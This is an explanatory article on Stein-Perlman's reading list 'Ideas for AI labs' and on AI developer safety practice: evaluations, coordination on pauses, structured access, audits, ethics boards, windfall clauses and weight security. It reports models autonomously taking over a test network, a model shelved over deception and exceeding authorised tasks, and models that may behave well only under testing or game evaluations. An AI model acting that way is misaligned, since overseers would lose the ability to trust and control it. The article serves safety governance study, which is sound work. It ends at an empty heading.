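# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Ideas for AI labs: Reading list"

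## What is this reading list, who wrote it, and for whom?

*Ideas for AI labs: Reading list* (2023) is an annotated list of things that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence could do to lower the risk of a catastrophe, with the papers and essays that propose them. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI governance, posted it on 24 April 2023 on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. "Labs" is the field's word for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which sell products as well as doing research.

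Most of the list is nested bullet points, each with a title, an author and a year, and sometimes a brief remark. Some bullets are instructions with no source, such as "Report incidents".

In January 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote in the thread *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes* about having dropped out of college to work on AI safety and having left AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The reading list was one of a run of posts. LessWrong's *AI Governance* page, which indexes posts on the subject, shows that Stein-Perlman published an essay on slowing AI down on 17 April 2023, two short pieces on how developers and the US government should ideally behave on 9 May, and a long compilation of developers' own statements on governance on 4 July. The list does not appear on the EA Forum page of Hauke Hillebrandt, an independent researcher to whom some readers may have seen it credited.

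In the spring of 2023, nobody had settled what a careful AI developer should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) that the leading companies had taken some measures but that "best practices have not yet emerged". They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Companies had released several powerful systems within a few months, millions of people were already using products built on them, and some of the companies had become more open about wanting to build AGI. Governments were only starting to respond. The White House had voiced concern, Britain had issued a white paper, and the European Union was still debating whether its planned AI Act should cover general-purpose systems.

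### The companion list on government policy

On 17 April, a week before the list for developers, Stein-Perlman posted *AI policy ideas: Reading list* (2023), which covers what governments, especially the US government, could do, such as passing a law or creating an agency. The list for developers covers measures that a company can take on its own authority. The two posts link to each other in their opening lines.

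The two lists partly overlap. Both include a 2020 report on how developers could make claims about their systems that others can verify, a 2022 paper on ways of sharing powerful models, and a 2023 paper on checking how a company trains its models by monitoring its computing hardware. That overlap is hard to avoid, because a scheme for outside checks concerns the company that would submit to it as much as the government that might demand it. Technical standards, the rules that industry and standards bodies agree on, don't fit neatly into either list. The policy list puts them under government tools, with the remark that they are "largely a non-government lever", while the list for developers puts them under ways of influencing other people's conduct.

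Neither list has much on relations between states. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in *AI policy ideas* that the list was "largely missing" anything beyond domestic policy and that international agreements seemed "particularly important and neglected".

### How the list is laid out

The post has five parts. The first, "Lists & discussion", has ten entries, mostly works that collect many proposals or argue about them at length. It begins with the paper by Schuett and colleagues, an expert survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Stein-Perlman calls the paper "the best collection of ideas for labs".

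The next two parts are "Levers" and "Desiderata". A lever is a kind of action that an actor can take, for whatever purpose. For instance, a developer can decide who may use its model, whether to shut out criminals or competitors. Stein-Perlman refers readers interested in levers first to Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), and then to a list of "affordances" in an earlier Stein-Perlman essay.

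A desideratum is an outcome or property worth having, stated without saying how to get it. One example, near the end of the list, is to "prevent new leading labs from appearing", which a developer might pursue by keeping its research secret or by lobbying for a licensing law. The short "Desiderata" section contains three sources, a bracketed note that more desiderata are implied elsewhere, and a comment that the subject might deserve its own post.

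The distinction is useful but imprecise. Stein-Perlman remarked that the list of affordances "may be more desiderata-y than lever-y", meaning that some of its supposed actions may really be goals. Limiting the spread of capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful, also appears twice, first in brackets among the desiderata and then as the opening sentence under a later heading, followed by papers about how a company might do it.

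That later heading belongs to the fourth and longest part, "Ideas", where most of the concrete proposals are. It has six headings:

- Coordination
- Transparency
- Publication practices
- Structured access to AI models (letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them the model itself)
- Governance structure
- Miscellanea

The last of these is a catch-all for both narrow and broad recommendations. One about rewarding people who report software flaws appears near an instruction to plan "for how to get from powerful AI to a great long-term future". Several works also appear under more than one heading, so the list has fewer sources than bullets. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind and others on testing models for extreme risks appears three times.

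The post ends with a "See also" section that lists a few more references, including a joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs on how to release language models.

### What the author warned readers about

Stein-Perlman described the list as written "mostly from an x-risk perspective". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This perspective shaped much of what he included. The list has no heading for biased decisions, invasions of privacy or lost jobs, which took up much of the wider debate about AI, and there would have been little reason to include a proposal that helped only with those.

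The organisation of the list also "black-boxes technical AI stuff, including technical AI safety", meaning that it treats technical work as a sealed unit and considers only what goes in and what comes out. The list recommends that developers do more safety research and share the results, but it doesn't specify which research, and its headings would be the same whichever technical method turned out to work. It is mainly about how a company behaves: what it publishes, whom it lets in, and what it promises to whom.

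Within each part, Stein-Perlman sorted only some of the sources, roughly by a mixture of relevance to existential risk, quality and influence, and admitted to not having read them all. A source's position is therefore weak evidence of how good it is, especially if that position is low. A handful of entries were also unavailable to most readers from the start, including a private literature review from 2021, an unpublished piece on publication norms, and a private reading list on information security that Stein-Perlman thought had little to offer on what developers should do.

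An entry on the list is something that somebody has proposed and that Stein-Perlman thought worth knowing about, but it is not always a recommendation. Stein-Perlman was frankest about watermarking, the practice of embedding a hidden mark in a model or its output so that others can trace it. The list includes a reference on the subject taken from a Future of Life Institute report, but Stein-Perlman did not know whether the reference was any good and wrote, "I am not excited about watermarking." Stein-Perlman added in parentheses that this did not imply excitement about everything else on the list, though most of the other ideas did seem exciting.

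### Which version survives

The reading list has changed since it was posted on 24 April 2023. The paper that Stein-Perlman ranks first did not exist then, because Schuett and colleagues ran the survey for it from 26 April to 8 May. LessWrong's index shows that Stein-Perlman shared the finished paper there on 15 May.

Stein-Perlman evidently went on adding items and correcting references until at least the middle of November 2023, although the line at the foot of the list still reads "Current as of: 9 July 2023". The list includes Bucknall and Trager's *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, published on 27 October, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, dated 13 November. It also cites the review by Maas, which came out in November, under its final title. The policy list, last updated on 10 July, still cites an earlier draft of that review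 under its old title.

The policy list was less well maintained. On 30 October 2023 Stein-Perlman wrote beneath it, "I haven't updated this in months", and mentioned new research that it did not cover, including work around the British government's AI summit.

Historians of the subject can use the surviving list as a fair guide to what a well-read researcher thought worth collecting by late 2023, but they can't tell from it what Stein-Perlman would have put first in April.

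### The discussion

The list drew little discussion. On the EA Forum, only the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied, a day after it appeared, objecting to its length. Miller wrote that busy people are much more likely to read three or four items of no more than 2,000 words each than a comprehensive list of everything they might read if they had weeks to spare. Miller therefore thought the ideal reading list on AI risk and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) would be 8,000 words at most, or about 40 minutes of reading.

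Stein-Perlman replied half an hour later that such a list "would be good too" but would fill a different niche. This one was "mostly meant for AI strategy researchers rather than busy laymen", and nobody was supposed to read it from cover to cover. Stein-Perlman added that it was not really about AI risk and certainly not about alignment, and that the aim was not to attract more readers, because engaging with the list would be a good use of time for only some people.

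The reply makes clear that the list is for specialists, so Miller had misjudged its audience. A specialist looking for papers on, say, company ethics boards wants a catalogue, which can be long. But Miller's worry has some force for specialists too. In the policy list, Stein-Perlman advised readers to study roughly the first five entries carefully and skip the rest of that section, and crossed out sources that seemed less useful. The only such guidance in the list for developers is a few words of praise and an ordering that Stein-Perlman admits is patchy.

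The other comments on the EA Forum are automated notices from The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, pointing to its evaluation of the GovAI survey. The dated notices are from April and June 2026, three years after the exchange with Miller. A copy of the LessWrong version of *Ideas for AI labs* shows no comments.

Votes were modest too, at 28 points on the EA Forum and 11 on LessWrong. An assessment of China's AI safety community, posted to LessWrong a few hours after the list, got 250 points and 94 comments. Reference lists seldom start arguments, so the lack of discussion is little evidence about whether the advice was sound, but it does mean that nobody tested the selection in public. Stein-Perlman had asked readers to "have a low bar" for suggesting additions. One reader proposed a batch of sources under *AI policy ideas*, and Stein-Perlman went through them one by one,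 but nobody did anything similar under the list for developers.

Eighteen months later, in October 2024, Stein-Perlman posted a successor, the *Lab governance reading list*, to help BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, prepare a session on the subject. He still put the GovAI survey first, but the list is much shorter, and for some items he recommends only a summary or an introduction, which is closer to what Miller had wanted. One commenter raised a deeper objection, asking for at least one or two pieces on the limits of the whole approach, and suggested covering OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and cases in which companies had allegedly misled the public.

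Another reader wondered whether such criticism was itself part of the field. The commenter replied by distinguishing two complaints. The first is that a developer has set a particular safety threshold too high, and proposing a better one is ordinary work within the field. The second is that the whole effort will fail because companies will keep their commitments vague, weaken them or break them under competitive pressure. The commenter's impression was that the first kind of complaint had been much more common a year earlier, and that support for the second had grown as complaints of the first kind accumulated.

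## What does the list ask developers to do before they train, release or publish?

A developer that followed the list would test its models for dangerous abilities and agree with its rivals not to train or deploy models that turn out too dangerous. It would offer its other models through a service it controls, and it would be slow to publish research that makes AI more powerful. Stein-Perlman's sources for these measures date from 2019 to 2023, when nobody had yet built the kind of model their authors feared.

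On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, unaided, in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

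### Testing for dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, from alignment evaluations, which check whether it is inclined to do them. Examples of such harm include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states.

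They list nine dangerous capabilities, among them deception, help with weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's control, earns money and pays for computers to run more AI systems. The entry on cyberattacks includes finding flaws in a system, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside, and escaping detection. The institute's test is relevant to the first three but provides little evidence about escaping detection, because nobody defends the network. It therefore doesn't show that either Astra model would get past a company's security staff.

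Developers can, however, switch off the safeguards without making such a test less sound. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. Whether the safeguards would stop a misuser is a separate question, which the developer considers when deciding on release.

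Before training, a developer tests earlier or smaller models and tries to forecast how the planned one will turn out. It then repeats the tests at regular intervals during the training run. If the results are bad enough, it delays or pauses the run. It can then look for the cause, change the training method, or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues also advise having other work ready for computers left idle by a delay or pause, and not promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

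Before deployment, the developer makes a second assessment of whether to release the model and under what restrictions. Staged deployment has no heading of its own on the list, but it comes up as part of this assessment. The developer releases the model to a few users first and widens access as evidence of safety builds up. It keeps watching for surprises, tests again after risky updates, and stays ready to withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues would extend the testing to internal use, because a model that helps write the company's software could plant flaws in it.

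GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network and its successors always did, so testing it there gave no warning of what they could do. The institute's small, weakly defended network did provide some warning, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat it in April 2026. This supports Shevlane and colleagues' advice to use tests with a wide range of difficulty.

If a model fails to break in during a test, it may still be able to do so, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. And if developers train their models on the tests, the results become meaningless. Shevlane and colleagues compare this danger to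 Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

Developers sometimes act on bad results. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in the newsletter *AI #195*, and is available even though OpenAI rates its cyber abilities "Critical".

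So GPT-6.1 was stopped because of how it behaved. This is compatible with Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, in which a developer may deploy a dangerous model if it has very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence that the model will behave as intended. At present, developers mostly judge for themselves whether the controls and evidence are strong enough. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that an outside auditor or a regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs.

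### Agreeing not to build or release dangerous models

On coordination, Stein-Perlman lists *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. Because safety work takes time and money, they argue, a company that cuts it gets ahead if being first is valuable, and its competitors then have a reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in about the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

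They set this out as a game. Suppose that two developers each have a model that can break into company networks, and that each can hold it back until its safeguards are ready or release it at once. Call the first developer's payoff *a* if both hold back, *b* if it alone holds back, *c* if it alone releases, and *d* if both release. Let *p* be the probability, in its estimation, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

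*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The developers have a collective action problem when both prefer *a* to *d* but the inequality fails for each of them. For example, if *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 2, holding back is worth 6*p* and releasing is worth 6*p* + 2, so releasing is better however much the developer trusts its rival. If fines or lost customers reduce *c* to 5, releasing is worth only 3*p* + 2, and holding back is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds.

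Shared tests and safety standards, which the list puts under this heading, can change those numbers. If both developers run the same network test and let others see the results, each has more reason to believe that the other is holding back, which raises *p*. A standard with penalties lowers *c*. Penalties seem to matter. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, generally considered a success, with a weaker scheme in the chemical industry, and suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator backs it.

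But Shevlane and colleagues point out that sharing results is also risky, because a developer that learns it is behind a rival may rush to catch up. They suggest that developers report alignment problems to each other promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes some high threshold.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is a simplification. Real companies can be more or less careful, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The argument also depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, and in many markets latecomers do better. Askell and colleagues offer the argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

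### The retreat from pledges to pause

Recent events look like those scenarios. Some developers had promised to pause even if nobody else did. They made these promises in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which test results trigger which precautions. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For some of the four, whether to pause now depends on what their competitors do.

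Anthropic has explained itself at length. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe its old policy, which set capability levels, the safeguards that each level required, and a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial left the matter unsettled while more powerful models appeared.
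- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's further argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost reported.

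This last argument is about *b*, the payoff to a developer that holds back alone, but Anthropic counts the harm to the world as well as to itself. The argument has some force if Anthropic really is more careful than the developers that would overtake it. It also weakens every other developer's reason to hold back. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described critics who now think such commitments are worthless, and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. The point about ambiguity is a better excuse in biology than in hacking, where a test can end with the model in control of the network.

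Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and risk reports every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes how conditional this support is. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once, on terms that others could verify. Nobody has offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

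### Shared limits and antitrust law

A later proposal, made on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is more specific. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

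Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such training can make a model much better at a task such as breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could leave the most worrying ability unchecked. A shared version of the institute's network test would measure that ability directly, but no others.

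Any such agreement also has to comply with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude against their customers. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

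Askell and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They advised companies to do joint research only where it promotes competition and complies with antitrust law, and they argued that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. That argument suits an agreement to share test methods better than an agreement to delay products, because a delay does leave customers with less, at least for a while.

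### Offering a model as a service

A developer that decides to let people use a model can publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or keep them private and offer structured access. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short essay the list cites, Shevlane recommends structured access because the developer can still limit what the model does or withdraw it after discovering serious harm.

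*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), the longer work behind the essay, describes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. Publishing the weights makes use controls nearly worthless, because users can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

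The difference is large for a model that can break into networks. A developer running it as a service could let approved security firms look for holes in their clients' systems, refuse requests from anyone else to attack a network, and close the accounts of people who kept trying. It could also limit the number of requests to make it harder for others to train a copy on the model's answers. If the developer published the weights instead, criminals could retrain the model and run it unobserved, and nobody could recall the weights.

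Publishing only part of a model doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers, who were worried about offensive output, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't make it work or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete chatbot.

Shevlane also says that OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, the best-known early case of releasing a model in stages, was not structured access. OpenAI published small versions first and larger ones later. The small versions were worse at everything, including useful tasks, and anyone could modify them. A staged release like this gives people time to react, but the developer can't undo a stage if something goes wrong.

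According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, and Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Such an order would have achieved little if people had already downloaded the weights.

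One objection is that all this leaves a few companies deciding who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane answers that being able to download a model gives people no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane is right about downloading, but that doesn't help a user whom a company has refused. Outside rules would help only if governments set them and used them well.

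Limited access to models can also constrain outside researchers. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access people needed. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour just by sending it questions and reading its answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside, usually needs access to the weights or the model's internal calculations. Of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample, none relied solely on a developer's ordinary online service. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with papers from five AI companies. In the interviews, however, seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, also said that access helped determine which projects they took on.

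Researchers who lack information about a model can also publish wrong explanations. One author attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't used it. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research service that would give trusted outsiders more information about models, let them retrain the models, and keep old versions available to them.

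Progress since then has been uneven. The UK institute's test with safeguards off shows that some outsiders get more access than the public does. But developers still typically give outside evaluators limited access, information and time, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce that is studying the security risks of wider access.

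### Holding back research

The list says that developers "should minimize/delay the diffusion of their capabilities research". A developer that keeps its weights private can still help its rivals by explaining how it made them. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, give the main reason for withholding such research, which is that even if nine developers in ten are careful, open publication helps the tenth, which may be the most likely to build and release something dangerous. Waiting also leaves a developer free to publish later, whereas publication can't be undone.

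Secrecy seems to delay small groups more than it delays the strongest rivals. When EleutherAI, a mostly part-time group, set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, it took many training settings from OpenAI's paper because finding its own would have cost too much. That probably saved it a few weeks at most on a project that lasted more than a year. If OpenAI had also released its training code, that would probably have saved EleutherAI about two months, but a large company such as Meta only about two weeks.

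Secrecy also provokes a reaction. Both Meta and BigScience, an international research project, released large models openly, partly because others had kept theirs closed.

Wasil and colleagues propose three procedures. A review board with members from a developer's technical safety, governance and security teams would review important papers and models before release. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. When they made a risky discovery, they would write it up, have it timestamped and keep it secret until another team published much the same thing. Robert Hooke set a precedent for this when he published his law of springs as an anagram to claim the discovery without revealing it.

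Each of these proposals has weaknesses, most of which the papers acknowledge. Board members may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper that the company's leaders like. People may treat the questionnaire as a formality. The researchers who waited would probably have to share the credit, and somebody would have to decide when two discoveries were similar enough for that.

Secrets also leak. If each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping one, the chance of a leak is about 39% when 100 people know it and 92% when 500 do. (Wasil and colleagues print 60% for the first figure, which is the chance that nobody talks.)

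A developer with a model that can break into networks would have to make several such decisions. The training method is capabilities research, so under the list's advice the company would not publish it. The test result is harder to classify. Shevlane and colleagues warn that publishing results can encourage others to build the same ability, and that the test materials and techniques for getting the best performance from a model could help attackers directly. But companies can't easily prepare for attacks they don't know are possible. The UK institute published its result and the cost of an attack, which gives defenders a reason to hurry but also lets attackers roughly estimate their budget.

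The list also asks developers to share their safety research, though a habit of secrecy can get in the way. *On closed-door AI safety research* criticizes the lengthy embargoes that safety work now goes through before publication. Its author accepts that developers should sometimes withhold hazardous results, but wants better ways to tell those cases from "unjustified hoarding", and hopes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a mandate to share safety information, will help.

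## What does it ask for in outside checks, security and company structure?

If a developer keeps its models and methods private, everyone else has to take its word that it is careful. The list therefore asks for transparency, which Stein-Perlman says "enables coordination (and some regulation)". In Askell and colleagues' game, a developer can't judge whether its rival will hold back if nobody can check what the rival says.

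### Safety claims that others can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. "With its safeguards on, our model can't take over a fully patched company network" is verifiable, but "We take security seriously" is not, because nothing would count against it.

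To support that claim, the developer would need a record of its tests and an argument for why they justify it. It might argue, for example, that the test network resembles real ones and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Auditors of safety-critical systems in other industries already use this framework, called Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

Publishing all the evidence for a developer's claims could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a developer or its model against stated criteria. The auditor can see the secret material under secure conditions and then tell the public whether the evidence supports the claims.

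An auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient, though. Brundage and colleagues consider licensing auditors or creating a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes and private bodies compete to oversee companies. They don't settle on either, and recommend a task force to study how to run and fund audits.

They also acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified. A test can show what a model does today, but not whether its developer will keep a promise to pause when a rival is ahead.

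### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes that outside auditors examine the developer, the model and the products that people build on it.

A governance audit covers the developer's procedures, records and lines of responsibility. For a model that can break into networks, the auditors might ask who could stop its release and whether that person had seen the test results. They need access to documents, premises and staff, including staff on projects the company prefers not to discuss publicly. The full report goes to the company's managers and directors and usually stays private.

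A model audit happens after initial training and before anyone adapts the model for a product. The auditors can adjust the model and inspect its training data much as the developer can, so they could run the network test themselves.

An application audit covers a particular product, such as a security firm's tool for finding holes in its clients' systems. The auditors check that the product's purpose is legal and within the uses the developer permits, and they keep monitoring its effects after launch. They can often do this by using public information and sending the product questions.

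Each audit informs the others. Application auditors use the weaknesses that model auditors find to decide where to look. Records of misuse go back to the developer, and governance auditors check whether the developer has a way to act on them.

Publicity alone can lead companies to improve their systems. When researchers showed that commercial systems for identifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women, all the companies quickly improved them. But such error rates are easy to measure. For truthfulness, Mökander and colleagues suggest a test of 817 questions on 38 subjects, but warn that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. Their other examples of what to audit are performance, robustness and how well a model keeps its training data private. An auditor worried about catastrophe would also have to test for dangerous capabilities.

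### Auditors inside the company

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers also need their own auditors. An internal audit team works inside the company but is independent of its senior managers and reports to the board of directors. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear.

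Suppose the head of risk tells the board that the network-breaking model is safe to release. The internal auditors would tell the board how far to trust that assessment. They might have found that the people who built the model also tested it, or that nobody had tested for a relevant ability.

An outside auditor is more independent, but internal auditors are there all year, so they can attend meetings, interview staff and notice when colleagues are complying with a safety policy only on paper. They can also give whistleblowers someone outside management's control to approach.

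In a 2024 revision, Schuett discusses the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. Auditors slow a company down, and senior managers may co-opt them. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but Schuett found no research on its effects at leading AI developers, and no public sign that any of them had an internal audit team.

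A company can also combine internal and outside auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "co-sourcing", in which the internal team controls the plan and the reporting while outside specialists join particular audits. That would help a company whose internal auditors don't know how to test a model for hacking ability.

### Designing an ethics board

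An ethics board is a group that a company sets up to promote ethical conduct. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide its design into five choices:

- what the board is responsible for, such as reviewing releases or advising the directors
- whether it is part of the company or a separate legal body
- who sits on it, for how long and how members leave
- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company
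- what money, information and other resources it has

The legal structure largely determines how much power the board can have. A company can close an internal board at any time, and it's very hard to make that board's decisions legally binding. An external board can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach. External members are freer to object, but they take longer to learn what is happening inside the company.

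Companies have had trouble with these boards. Google closed one a week after announcing it, following protests over its members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Of the boards that Schuett and colleagues examined, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those were about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

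A board that can meet only at the company's request may be unable to respond to an emergency, and one that needs too large a majority will tend to do nothing. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, far too few to review a series of model releases. A board whose decisions bind the company is the most likely to stop a dangerous release, but Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to resist one because it would take power away from them.

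### Giving away extreme profits

Under a windfall clause, a developer would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. It would make this promise long before it had any serious prospect of such profits. The list cites the full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). A shorter paper with the same main title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives an illustrative schedule, in which the donation rates rise in brackets, as with income tax. The brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

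| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 a company makes $5 trillion in profit and gross world product is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

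O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early would be cheap. They assume a 1% chance that a signatory reaches such profits and then pays that sum every year forever, and they discount future payments at about 10% a year. The expected cost is $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This result depends heavily on the discount rate. Their figure implies a rate closer to 11%, and a rate of exactly 10% would give roughly $1 billion.

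Their legal argument also relies on the low expected cost, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was expected to cost when the company promised it, much as they would judge share options that later become very valuable. The argument weakens as a company's prospects improve.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better, but a clause needs only the company's consent and can send money abroad. They also worry that companies would use loopholes or break the promise. The top rate might also discourage investment. For example, a project that returns 20% would return 15% after a 25% corporate tax, and a clause that took half of that would leave 7.5%.

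Brundage and colleagues suggest that sharing the benefits of AI could make companies less eager to race, because each would gain from the others' success. The illustrative schedule would do little to reduce that eagerness, because the winner would keep about 90% of its profit and so have nearly as much reason to be first.

### Security

Structured access works only if nobody steals the model weights, but the list contains little on security beyond an instruction to improve it and a mention of the private reading list.

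RAND supplied much more in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer at each level should be able to keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. the most capable state hackers in their routine operations
5. the same hackers when the target is a top priority

The recommended measures include keeping copies of the weights on only a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and guarding against disloyal employees. A developer can use the levels to match its security to the danger. Weights that criminals would want need at least the third level, while weights that could decide a conflict between states may need the fifth, which RAND judged unachievable at the time.

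The levels have influenced at least some developers. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers praised how Google DeepMind uses them in its safety framework. But the institute can't assess how well companies protect their weights, because the companies rarely disclose enough. An auditor with confidential access could check this without publishing details that would help a thief.

### Bounties, incidents and shared research

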